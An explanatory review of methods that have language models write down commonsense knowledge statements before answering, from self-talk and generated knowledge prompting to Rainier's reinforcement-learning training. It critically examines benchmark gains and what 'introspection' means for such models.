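# Can language models introspect on their own commonsense knowledge? Training methods, failures and tests

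## What it means for a model to introspect on commonsense knowledge

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. From that writing it picks up a good deal of commonsense knowledge, which is everyday knowledge about objects, people, events and quantities that speakers usually leave unsaid, such as that water runs downhill or that a trip abroad takes longer than a walk. Since 2022, some researchers have had models write down such knowledge before answering a question. They call this step knowledge introspection and the resulting short sentences knowledge statements. They want models to give more correct answers and people to be able to see what an answer rests on. The second aim succeeds only if the written statement contributed to the answer, which the word "introspection" suggests but does not establish.

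### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's stored parameters don't change during this process. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that the growing text contains the whole history, and that one model could continue another model's history as if it had written it. So once the model has written "Cows produce milk", it takes that sentence as input, just as it does the question.

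The same probabilities can score an answer that someone else supplies. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *RAINIER*, score a candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$ by the average log probability of its tokens, and then turn the scores of all candidates in the set $A$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$S(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i\mid q,a_{<i}),\qquad P(a\mid q)=\frac{e^{S(a\mid q)}}{\sum_{a'\in A}e^{S(a'\mid q)}}$$

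Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the logarithm. That would make the least likely candidate win, so it is almost certainly a slip.)

Averaging over tokens keeps longer answers from being penalized for their length. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of "nutritious fluid" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the single token "pork" 0.25. The product for "nutritious fluid" is only 0.1, so it would lose to "pork", but its geometric mean per token is about 0.32, so it wins. If those are the only two candidates, it gets 56% and "pork" gets 44%. The margin is the correct answer's average log probability minus that of the best wrong answer, here about 0.235. *CRYSTAL* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) avoids the length problem by giving each option a letter and scoring only the letter.

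In direct answering, the model's input contains only the question and its options. Knowledge-grounded answering adds a knowledge statement to that input.

Researchers compare the two on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Six recur throughout this literature. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2023) collects the human accuracies below from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, but does not include Winogrande.

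| Benchmark | What it tests | Sample item, shortened | Options | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | general everyday knowledge | Where would one find a hamburger: a fast food restaurant, a mouth, a cow circus? | 5 | 88.9% |
| OpenBookQA | general facts, many from school science | Which way is someone walking who goes against the compass arrow? | 4 | 89.3% |
| QASC | science facts that have to be combined | What comes from cows? | 8 | 93.0% |
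| PIQA | how physical things behave | To make an outdoor pillow, does one blow into a tin can or a trash bag? | 2 | 94.5% |
| Social IQA | people's motives and actions | What did Taylor have to do before teaching maths in schools? | 3 | 86.9% |
| Winogrande | which of two nouns fits a gap | At a budget meeting that ran long, was it the meeting or the budget that was boring? | 2 | – |

Random guessing gets half of the PIQA items right and one in eight of the QASC items. The score depends only on the answer, so a correct letter earns full credit whatever the model wrote before it.

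The eight options for the cow question are pork, can be organic, holding nutrients, drinking water, rice, antigens, nutritious fluid and corn, and "nutritious fluid" is marked as correct. Crystal, a model Liu and colleagues built in 2023, answers in two passes. The first input contains the question, the options and the cue "Knowledge:", and the model writes "Cows produce milk." The second input repeats the first, adds this statement and ends with the cue "Answer:", and the model outputs G, the letter for "nutritious fluid".

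"Cows produce milk" supports the answer "nutritious fluid" only if milk is a nutritious fluid, which the model never wrote down. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this missing premise and call it implicit knowledge. QASC's questions require a solver to combine facts, so the premise is probably just the second fact needed. But the written sentence supports at least three of the eight options, because milk can also be organic and certainly contains nutrients. Choosing "nutritious fluid" over the others depends on a sense of which phrase properly answers "what comes from", which no one would think to write down.

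### Two meanings of "introspection"

In the work that began with Rainier in 2022, introspecting means writing down knowledge relevant to a question. The resulting statement is about the world, such as a fact about cows that a children's encyclopaedia could contain, and makes no claim about the model. Rainier writes statements that a second, unchanged model uses to answer the question, so they cannot be the answering model's reports on itself.

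Philosophers and psychologists use "introspection" to mean a person's way of finding out about their own mind. Comșa and Shanahan reduce this to a definition that could apply to a language model without assuming it is conscious. They count a self-report as introspective, in this strict sense, if it correctly describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

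They test the definition on two exchanges with Google's Gemini models. In one, the model writes a short poem about elephants and then describes its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing so. Some of the other steps might correspond loosely to something in the computation, but by far the likeliest source of the description is the mass of human writers' accounts in the training text, and Comșa and Shanahan reject the case. The other exchange concerns the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw of each token is. The model has no direct reading of it. Asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature, the model at a setting of 0.5 produced a flat fact about the largest land animals and concluded "LOW"; at 1.5 it produced something about hordes stampeding for love and concluded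 "HIGH". The setting shaped the style and the style led to the verdict, so the causal chain is there and the case passes. (They chose these exchanges as illustrations. They did not measure how often the model gets it right, and they note that its judgment is not always accurate.)

Researchers dispute whether that should count as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare it to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else used on them and announces a fever. The announcement is correct and the temperature caused it, but nobody would call it introspection. They also require privileged access, meaning that the model's reports about itself must be better than an outsider could produce with no more computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence both for and against models having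 such access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets further conditions, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts. One is that the causal path must stay inside the model, which would rule out the elephant sentence, where the path runs through text that anyone can read.

All of these definitions agree that a correct statement is not enough for introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such systems) only because its developers trained it to. Similarly, a knowledge statement such as "Cows produce milk" becomes a report about the model only when someone adds a claim such as "and the model knows this" or "and this is why it answered G", and each added claim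 needs its own evidence.

### Four questions about a knowledge statement

1. Is the statement true? One checks it against the world.
2. Does the model hold it? The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the statement, for example from the probabilities the model assigns or from its answers to other questions. What a model has shown in this way is its demonstrated knowledge.
3. Does the answer depend on it? An experimenter removes or alters the statement and sees whether the answer moves. Researchers call a stated reason faithful to the degree that it really determines the answer.
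4. Does the report rest on access that an outsider lacks? The test is whether another model, with the same input and a comparable amount of computation, could have produced an equally good report.

A yes to one of these does not carry over to the others, as a few invented cases show.

A model writes that an ostrich egg outweighs a hen's egg. When an experimenter rewords the question five ways, the model picks the hen's egg four times. The statement was true, but the model does not hold it; the first wording happened to bring it out. Another model writes "Bats are blind", gives that sentence a high probability in every wording, and predicts that a bat will ignore a lamp. It holds the claim as firmly as a model can hold anything, and the claim is false. ("Hold" is a better word than "know" for this reason.)

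A model is asked how penguins leave an island. It writes "Penguins can fly" and answers "by air". When that sentence is deleted, it answers "by swimming", and it gets every other penguin question right. Its first answer depended completely on a false statement that, on all other evidence, the model does not hold. The opposite failure is harder to notice because the statement and the answer both look right. A model writes "Ice melts in a warm room", which is true and which it holds by any test, and then picks "a puddle". But it picks "a puddle" by the same margin when the experimenter replaces the sentence with one about trains, so its answer didn't depend on the sentence about ice.

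Access is also separate from whether a statement is true, held or used. Suppose a model writes "Wood floats on water", holds it and answers from it, but a second model that sees only the question predicts both the statement and the answer just as well. The first model's statement is true, held and used, but it is no evidence of access, because the question alone was enough to predict it. Now suppose a model makes hundreds of reports about its own errors, such as "I hold that bats are blind", and is more accurate than any outsider with the same input and computing budget. The model is drawing on information the outsiders lack, even though bats can see and even if none of its answers depend on the reports. Song and colleagues require only that the process be more reliable than an outsider's, so a few of the reports could also be wrong about what the model holds.

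From the published example for the cow question, we can answer only one of the four questions: the statement is true. The example doesn't show whether the statement mattered. Liu and colleagues print a direct answer, "pork", next to Crystal's, but it came from a separate model trained without knowledge statements. To learn whether "Cows produce milk" changed Crystal's answer from "pork" to "nutritious fluid", one would have to run Crystal without that statement.

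### Why commonsense is a hard case

In arithmetic or formal logic, the premises are on the page and each step can be checked. Neither is true of commonsense questions, even when people answer them. Two papers with Jiacheng Liu as first author cite the same book, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), but describe people in opposite ways. In the Rainier paper (2022), humans can generally introspect the reasons for their conclusions. In the Crystal paper (2023), the underlying knowledge is often obscure "even to humans", who mainly rely on intuition for such problems. Judging by Philosophy Now's review, *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, the Crystal paper is closer to the book, in which an intuition gives a person a belief but not the reasons for it, and most of the intuition stays out of sight. Mercier and Sperber (2009) had earlier proposed, in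 the chapter *Intuitive and reflective inferences*, that deliberate reasoning serves mainly to produce and evaluate arguments between people. If they are right, people may well put together their reasons for an obvious answer afterwards, for the listener.

In a classic study, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. The paper also describes a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier would casually set one cord swinging, and people typically made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint,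 even after persistent questioning. When Maier had first shown a useless hint, everyone who saw it credited the useless hint.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in such cases report whatever would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. These reports are often right because plausible causes are often the real ones, but an observer's guess would be right for the same reason. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know many private facts, such as what they are attending to, what they feel and what has happened to them. They doubt that people can observe the mental processes that produce their answers. For example, someone asked for their mother's maiden name can give it at once without knowing how they recalled it. For a model, "Cows produce milk" is like the name, and "I chose G because cows produce milk" is like an account of how the name came to mind.

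The 1977 researchers acknowledge three limits to their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. The evidence also doesn't show that people could never report a process accurately, for instance if someone interrupted them in the middle of it.

Commonsense datasets usually don't list the knowledge needed to answer each question, as Liu and colleagues note in the Rainier paper. This makes introspection hard to study in models, because human judges have to decide case by case what a question requires. For the pillow question in the table above, Bian and colleagues asked ChatGPT what knowledge was required, and it listed five items. The judges accepted two, that one must understand what an outdoor pillow is and be familiar with the materials. They had to add that a tin can is hard while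 a trash bag is soft, and that people like soft pillows. Only these two additions distinguish the two options. ChatGPT had also listed knowing how to tie a rubber band, which both options call for.

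## Prompting a model to write down background knowledge

Knowledge-grounded answering needs a source of statements, and the easiest one to use is a language model without further training. A researcher writes a prompt, an input that sets up the task, and the model continues it with knowledge statements.

### Self-talk

In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) had models ask and answer their own questions. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote pairs of openings, one for a question and one for its answer. In one of their examples, a Winogrande item about Brett, Ian and an internship, the question is who found a job less quickly after graduating.

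1. The input is the item followed by "What is the purpose of", and the model adds "the internship?" It writes five questions for each opening, with at most six new tokens in each.
2. The input is now the item, the new question and "The purpose of the internship is". The model adds "to help people find jobs". It writes ten answers to each question, of at most ten tokens.
3. The program discards the questions and keeps the answers as knowledge statements.
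4. A scoring model, which may be a different one, computes the average log probability of the item with one option filled in and one statement added. It does this for every pairing. Each option keeps its best score, and the option with the highest score wins.

This procedure doesn't check whether a statement is true or relevant. Shwartz and colleagues showed crowd workers statements that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers rated most of them relevant and factually correct, but only about 40% helpful. For an item on how to sharpen a pencil, the statement that corrected the answer began "The properties of a you sharpen a pencil, are that it will not break". Shwartz and colleagues suggest that such text works by adding related words that make the right option more probable. The raters may also have been a little strict, because when the researchers reviewed a sample of the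 relevant but "unhelpful" statements, a tenth contained knowledge that the raters had apparently found too trivial.

The paper ends with a wish for a model capable of "introspection", meaning one that knows what it doesn't know. This use of the word concerns the model itself, so it is closer to the strict sense than the meaning the word had taken on in this literature two years later.

### Generated knowledge prompting

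Templates limit what a model can write, and people have to devise new ones for each benchmark. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a prompt containing a one-line instruction, five example questions each paired with a useful statement, and the new question. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, then writes 20 statements (5 on one benchmark), and a second model uses them to answer the question.

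The demonstrations should supply a premise without giving away the answer. For "penguins have ___ wings", the researchers wrote "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." They rejected "Penguins have two wings" because it leaves nothing to infer. They didn't always follow this rule. For the true-or-false claim "Greece is larger than Mexico", they used a search-engine snippet that gives both areas and adds that Mexico is 1,389% larger.

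The table lists the gains the two papers originally reported, as percentages of correct answers. In COPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. In MC-TACO it answers questions about time, in NumerSense it fills in missing number words, and in CommonsenseQA 2.0 it judges whether claims are true or false. "Fine-tuned" models had further training on question-answering data.

| Method | Benchmark | Answering model | Direct | With statements |
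| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-talk, 2020 | COPA (development set) | DistilGPT-2 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| | CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 Large | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| | MC-TACO | GPT-2 Medium; XL with statements | 50.6 | 58.0 |
| | Social IQA | GPT-2 Large; XL with statements | 41.1 | 43.9 |
| | PIQA | GPT-2 XL | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| | Winogrande | GPT-2 XL | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| Generated knowledge, 2021 | NumerSense | T5-11B | 64.1 | 72.5 |
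| | CommonsenseQA (development set) | T5-11B | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| | QASC | T5-11B | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| | CommonsenseQA (development set) | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| | QASC | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 80.3 |

Some of these gains are weaker than they look. Shwartz and colleagues picked the best setup for each column separately, so on MC-TACO and Social IQA the model that answered with statements was larger than the one that answered without them. Averaged over all their answering models, self-talk added about 2 to 3 points on MC-TACO and 4 on PIQA, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on CommonsenseQA. In the later paper, the fine-tuned CommonsenseQA row is practically no evidence that the knowledge helped, because random sentences that GPT-3 wrote without seeing the question did slightly better (85.4%) than its knowledge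 statements. When T5-11B answered CommonsenseQA, 20 guesses at the answer from GPT-3 helped more than 20 statements (51.8% against 47.3%), though statements were clearly better than guesses on NumerSense and QASC.

In most of these experiments, one model supplies knowledge to another, so they don't show whether a model can benefit from its own statements. Liu and colleagues tested this on NumerSense, where GPT-3 gained 9 points from statements it had written itself. So the gain can't always come from a bigger model passing facts to a smaller one. Without extra training, though, the model writing the statements does need to be large. Versions of GPT-3 with 0.4 and 1.3 billion parameters gave T5-11B no significant help, while the versions with 6.7 and 175 billion added 5.0 and 10.5 points. In the Rainier paper, Liu and colleagues later got useful statements from a much smaller model by training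 it to write them.

These results are now out of date. Molfese, Conia and colleagues (2024) tested newer models in *ZEBRA*. Microsoft's Phi-3-Small got 77.2% on CommonsenseQA from the question alone, nearly twice T5-11B's score. With Llama-3 as the answering model, both of the older methods scored slightly lower on average than direct answering.

### Keeping the most confident answer

With 20 statements in hand, the answering model in generated knowledge prompting runs 21 times, once on the bare question and once with each statement in front of it. The program keeps the answer that reached the highest probability in any run:

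$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;\max_{0\le m\le M}P(a\mid q_m)$$

Here $q_0$ is the question alone, $q_m$ is the question with the $m$-th statement in front, and $M$ is the number of statements. The statement from the winning run is the one that the paper displays next to the answer. (Self-talk's last step has the same form.)

One QASC question asks what sponges primarily eat. Given only the question, T5-11B assigns "cartilage" a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer, "krill and plankton", roughly zero. With "Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms" in front, "krill and plankton" gets 0.99. The answer changes because 0.99 is higher than 0.95. The margin is smaller for the claim that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. The fine-tuned Unicorn model gives the wrong answer, "yes", a probability that rounds to 1.00. With "The player with the lowest score wins"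 in front, it gives "no" a probability that also rounds to 1.00, and the correct answer is chosen by a margin of less than one percentage point.

The rule could as easily have picked a wrong answer, because a single run can override all the others. Suppose a model gives "a puddle" a probability of 0.90 when it sees the question about melting ice alone, and also when it sees the question with any of 19 of the 20 statements. With the last statement, "Ice turns straight into vapour", it gives "a cloud" 0.95. The rule then picks "a cloud" and displays the vapour sentence as the knowledge behind it. Averaging the 21 runs would have kept "a puddle" as the answer, at 0.86.

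Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities and multiplying them. On the QASC development questions, T5-11B got 48.2% without statements, 58.3% with the most confident answer, 56.3% with averaging and 55.9% with multiplication. Taking the most confident answer worked best, so freak statements like the one about vapour can't have done much net damage. But counting every statement equally still gave about four fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the one right statement.

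A bigger problem with treating the displayed statement as an account of what the model knows is that the program chooses it after computing how each statement affects the answer. GPT-3 draws its statements independently, so if all 20 are different, the displayed one had a one-in-twenty chance of being the first. Liu and colleagues also delete repeats, so a sentence that GPT-3 wrote fifteen times counts no more than one it wrote once. This discards useful information, because how often a model writes something is at least weak evidence of whether the model believes it. The first statement, or all 20 together, would better show what the model would say about sponges.

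The rule does give some evidence of whether the answer depends on the statement. One run always uses the question alone, which shows what the model would have answered without any statement. For the question about sponges, that answer was "cartilage".

Two experts in language processing rated up to 50 selected statements from each of two benchmarks, all of which had changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. They judged 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer helpful, compared with 40% for self-talk. Both figures cover only selected statements that had corrected an answer. The model that wrote the statements was much stronger than the one used for self-talk, and the raters and benchmarks also differed, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the gap. The selection method probably contributed little, because Liu and colleagues found that rejected statements were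 only slightly less factual and helpful.

### Reciting a passage

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to factual questions like those in quizzes and search queries. It compares the model to a student asked in an exam for the tenth decimal of π. No textbook contains the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but many print the digits in a row, so the student recites them and counts. Likewise, it may be easier for a model to reproduce a passage like those in its training text than to give the answer directly.

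The prompt contains a few questions, each with a relevant passage, and the model writes a passage for the new question. The model then receives a second prompt, with this passage followed by some example questions and answers, and answers the new question. The model repeats this procedure 20 times, and its most frequent answer becomes the final one. When a question needs two facts, the model writes two passages, one after the other. For example, if the question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, the model can first write that the family runs the Oberoi Group. With that name in the text, it can then write where the group is based.

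On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, this raised Google's UL2 from 48.7% to 53.4% and Meta's OPT-30B from 45.9% to 49.0%. Direct answering used only one attempt per question, so some of the gain may come from the vote.

Taking a majority vote is safer in one respect than choosing the most confident answer, because a single odd passage can't determine the outcome. But for about 20% of the questions, the correct answer was among the 20 answers and lost the vote.

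The models' "recitations" included false statements. When asked whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States, a model placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago in four successive samples. At least three of those passages are false, but the vote would still come out right because the question needs only "American", which all four support. Together, the samples also suggest that the model has learned the band's nationality but not its home town, which no single passage would have revealed.

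Sun and colleagues also checked whether individual passages contained the correct answer. UL2 answered incorrectly in 8% of attempts even though the passage contained the answer, and answered correctly in 12% even though the passage didn't. That 12% makes up about a quarter of UL2's correct attempts. In those cases the model may have inferred the answer from what the passage did contain, or answered as it would have without any passage.

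### Knowledge statements and reasoning traces

Sun and colleagues compared recitation with chain-of-thought prompting, where the demonstrations contain a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that leads up to the answer. One demonstration asks which of two magazines started first. Its trace gives their founding years, 1844 and 1989, in two sentences and then concludes, "So Arthur's Magazine was started first." The first two sentences are premises and could serve as knowledge statements. The last is a step, which draws a conclusion from the premises but adds no new fact about the magazines.

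On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, Google's PaLM-62B scored 20.5% with direct answering, 23.7% with reasoning traces and 26.5% with recited passages. This time, both traces and recitation used a vote over 20 attempts. But the two prompts also contain different facts, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test writing premises against writing steps. For a question about which of two magazines is older, the recitation prompt has a passage about a periodical called Arthur, founded in 2002, which would wrongly make the other magazine the older one. Recitation still scored higher, which suggests that the demonstrations mostly teach a format.

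Commonsense questions need few reasoning steps, and a trace can easily consist only of those steps, without the background knowledge behind them. For the hamburger question from CommonsenseQA, a model might write: "We need a place where people find hamburgers. A mouth and a cow circus are unlikely. The best option is a fast food restaurant." This reads like reasoning, but it omits the deciding fact that fast food restaurants sell hamburgers. A reader could check whether that fact is true and look for it in the model's other answers, whereas "A mouth is unlikely" mostly restates the choice.

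### Retrieving worked examples

ZEBRA, the newest of the prompting methods, blurs this distinction by looking up demonstrations for each question instead of using the same five every time. One example in the paper is a question about where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, with "bank" and "hotel lobby" among the options.

1. A small search model finds similar questions in a collection, together with their options and explanations. One of them asks where to find a revolving door at a place where one spends the night, and its explanation mentions hotel lobbies and banks.
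2. The language model gets these examples and the new question, and writes that banks use revolving doors as a security measure.
3. The same model gets the question, the options and this explanation, and picks "bank".

Molfese and colleagues trained the search model but left the language models unchanged. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote most of the explanations in the collection, with access to the correct answers. With five examples per question, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 69.1% to 73.6% for Mistral-7B and from 85.0% to 86.4% for Phi-3-Small. When the examples came from CommonsenseQA instead of the benchmark's own training questions, scores fell by about 1.6 points on average, so the examples don't have to match the benchmark closely.

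ZEBRA writes one list of explanations and answers once, so it doesn't choose among statements by their effect. But its prompt instructs the model to write explanations that "support the most likely option" and refute the others. This requires the model to favour an option before it writes any knowledge down. The sentence about banks and revolving doors is the question with the answer filled in, much like the "Penguins have two wings" that Liu and colleagues had ruled out. Molfese and colleagues identify this problem in explanations that people wrote for CommonsenseQA with the answers at hand, such as "It is the carpet that could go on top of wood". The four models they tested averaged 94% with these explanations and 73% without, a difference they attribute mostly to a shortcut. They don't consider whether some of ZEBRA's gain has the same source.

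## Training a separate model to supply useful knowledge

None of these prompting methods changes the model that writes the statements. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small model, Rainier, only to write knowledge statements. A second model, UnifiedQA-large, receives the question and one of these statements and picks an answer. Its parameters stay fixed during training because Liu and colleagues wanted statements that would help any answering model. If the two models had changed together, the statements might have worked only for that pair.

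The datasets contain no such statements to train on, so Liu and colleagues trained Rainier in two stages. Rainier first learned to imitate statements written by GPT-3, then learned by trial and error which statements move UnifiedQA towards the right answer.

### Stage one: copying GPT-3

Rainier starts as T5-large, a general-purpose Google model with 0.77 billion parameters, and is trained to imitate GPT-3-Curie, which has 13 billion. Liu and colleagues used the six datasets in the first section's table plus ARC and AI2Science, two sets of school science questions. They got 20 statements from GPT-3-Curie for each training question through generated knowledge prompting, with examples such as the question "how do you flood a room?" and the statement "Too much water can cause flooding".

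This stage trains Rainier by ordinary imitation. Given a question $q$ and its options, training makes GPT-3's statement $k$ more probable by minimizing $-\log p(k\mid q)$ over all the pairs. Liu and colleagues call these statements "silver" labels because no human had written or approved them. They also didn't filter out false statements, so Rainier learned from those too.

### Stage two: rewarding statements that help

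In stage two, Rainier writes a statement and a program runs UnifiedQA twice, once with the statement and once without it. If $m_k$ is the margin with the statement and $m_0$ the margin without it, the reward is

$$r=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(m_k)-\tanh(m_0)\right]$$

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, so a change in the input matters most around the point where the answer flips.

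Suppose UnifiedQA gets a question wrong with a margin of −1.2, which makes the best wrong answer about 3.3 times as probable as the correct one. A statement raises the margin to +0.8, so the correct answer becomes about 2.2 times as probable as its closest rival. The reward is half the difference between tanh(0.8), which is 0.664, and tanh(−1.2), which is −0.834, or about 0.75.

| Margin without the statement | Margin with it | Reward |
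| --- | --- | --- |
| −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.75 |
| +0.8 | −1.2 | −0.75 |
| +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.15 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| −3.0 | −0.2 | +0.40 |

Liu and colleagues describe the reward as close to +1 when a statement corrects a wrong answer, but this is true only if the margin is large both before and after. In the last two rows, a statement that corrects a narrowly wrong answer gets a reward of 0.10, while one that leaves the answer wrong gets 0.40.

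These examples use the average log probability as the answer score, without the stray minus sign in the Rainier paper. The Crystal paper supports this reading because Liu and colleagues restate the same reward there using raw scores that rise with probability.

Before stage two starts, the stage-one model writes one statement for every training question, and the program records the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for these statements. During stage two, it subtracts this mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. A statement that helps only as much as the average stage-one statement therefore scores about zero.

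The other adjustment is a penalty for drifting away from the stage-one model:

$$R=r-\beta\,\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(k\mid q)}{p_{\text{stage one}}(k\mid q)},\qquad \beta=0.2$$

A statement that has become ten times as probable as it was after stage one incurs a penalty of 0.46. The penalty is meant to keep the statements fluent and meaningful. Without it, Rainier could start producing text like self-talk's garbled sentence about sharpening a pencil, which corrected an answer without making sense. But the penalty only compares Rainier's text with what its earlier version would have written, so a false sentence in GPT-3's style incurs no extra penalty.

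### How PPO turns the reward into training

The reward arrives only when the statement is complete, and it doesn't indicate which words earned it. Because words are discrete, the program also can't trace the reward back through UnifiedQA and nudge each word in a better direction. Reinforcement learning handles this by sampling outputs and making the ones with high rewards more probable. Liu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games. (A simpler method, REINFORCE, had given them unpromising results.)

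1. Rainier writes one statement for each of 64 questions, and the program computes $R$ for each statement.
2. A value model, which is another T5-large with a single number as its output, estimates after every token what the final reward will be.
3. From these estimates the program computes an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things turned out than the value model had expected at that point.
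4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It makes four such updates on the same batch, and also trains the value model to predict rewards better.

With $V_t$ for the value estimate just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward at that token (zero everywhere except at the end), the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}0.95^{\,t'-t}\,\delta_{t'},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

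Suppose Rainier has generated "Cows produce" and the value model predicts a final reward of 0.2. After Rainier adds "milk", the prediction rises to 0.6, and the finished statement receives a reward of 0.7. The advantage for "milk" is the 0.4 increase plus 95% of the later 0.1 increase, or about 0.5. The previous word, "produce", also gets credit for the 0.4 increase, but somewhat less.

Repeated updates on one batch can go too far, because the batch is small and the advantages are only estimates. PPO therefore limits what an update can gain. If $\nu_t$ is the token's new probability divided by the one it had when Rainier wrote the statement, PPO maximizes the average of

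$$\min\!\left(\nu_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\nu_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

where "clip" replaces anything below 0.8 or above 1.2 with that limit. Once "milk" has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further brings no benefit until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With this limit the average was 0.82, and with no limit or penalty it was −0.39, mostly because of one task that went very badly.

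The limit applies to each batch separately, so over a million training statements Rainier could still move far from the stage-one model in small steps. The drift penalty keeps it close to that model. The procedure uses a lot of memory for such a small model, because the program has to keep Rainier, its stage-one version, the value model and UnifiedQA loaded at the same time.

### Accuracy with Rainier's statements

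At test time Rainier writes ten statements per question, and the most-confident-answer rule selects among the runs. Rainier's statements raise average accuracy from 55.07% to 60.36% on datasets it trained on, compared with 59.54% when GPT-3-Curie supplies the statements and 56.66% when GPT-3-Curie fills in Self-talk's templates. These averages cover only five of the eight training datasets. Liu and colleagues report the other three in an appendix, split into five parts. Averaging their figures for each part gives the second and third rows below.

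| Development questions | No statements | GPT-3-Curie's statements | Rainier's statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five training datasets (headline) | 55.07 | 59.54 | 60.36 |
| Three other training datasets, in five parts | 65.82 | 66.54 | 64.80 |
| All ten parts | 60.45 | 63.04 | 62.58 |
| Four datasets not used in training | 39.59 | 45.00 | 41.53 |

Across all the datasets Rainier trained on, its gain is about 2 points rather than 5, and GPT-3-Curie's statements help slightly more. Liu and colleagues suspect that Rainier didn't help on the three appendix datasets because UnifiedQA had already trained on them. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3's statements still helped on four of the five parts.

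The last row is more disappointing. Liu and colleagues write that Rainier gives larger and more consistent gains than GPT-3, but on new datasets GPT-3's statements add 5.4 points and Rainier's add 1.9. On NumerSense, UnifiedQA scores 26.5% alone, 30.0% with Rainier's statements and 38.0% with GPT-3's. Of the four new datasets, Rainier's statements help more than GPT-3's only on QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity changes with another. Rainier still comes impressively close to GPT-3 on the training datasets for a model about one seventeenth the size.

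These scores may also slightly overstate Rainier's performance. Liu and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on the validation questions, which appear to be the same development questions used in the table. On the separate test questions, the five-dataset average rose from 55.21% to 59.56%, a gain one point smaller than on the development questions. On the four new datasets, the average rose from 41.85% to 43.76%, the same gain as on the development questions.

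### Which parts of the training matter

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of Rainier without one or both stages.

| Source of the statements | Five training datasets | Four new datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statements | 55.07 | 39.59 |
| T5-large with neither stage | 53.29 | 36.72 |
| Stage two only | 53.68 | 36.83 |
| Stage one only | 57.00 | 40.70 |
| Both stages | 60.36 | 41.53 |

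Reinforcement learning alone achieves almost nothing, presumably because T5-large hardly ever writes a helpful statement for the reward to strengthen before it has learned to imitate GPT-3. After imitation training, reinforcement learning adds 3.4 points on the training datasets but only 0.8 on new ones, so most of what it teaches seems specific to the training datasets. More than half of the small total gain on new datasets comes from imitating GPT-3.

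The exact form of the reward matters less. Four alternatives gave these results:

| Reward | Five training datasets | Four new datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rainier's reward | 60.36 | 41.53 |
| Rise in the correct answer's probability | 60.69 | 40.91 |
| Correct answer's probability with the statement | 59.11 | 40.61 |
| +1 for correcting an answer, −1 for spoiling one, otherwise 0 | 58.32 | 41.16 |
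| Rise in the correct answer's score | 58.26 | 39.86 |

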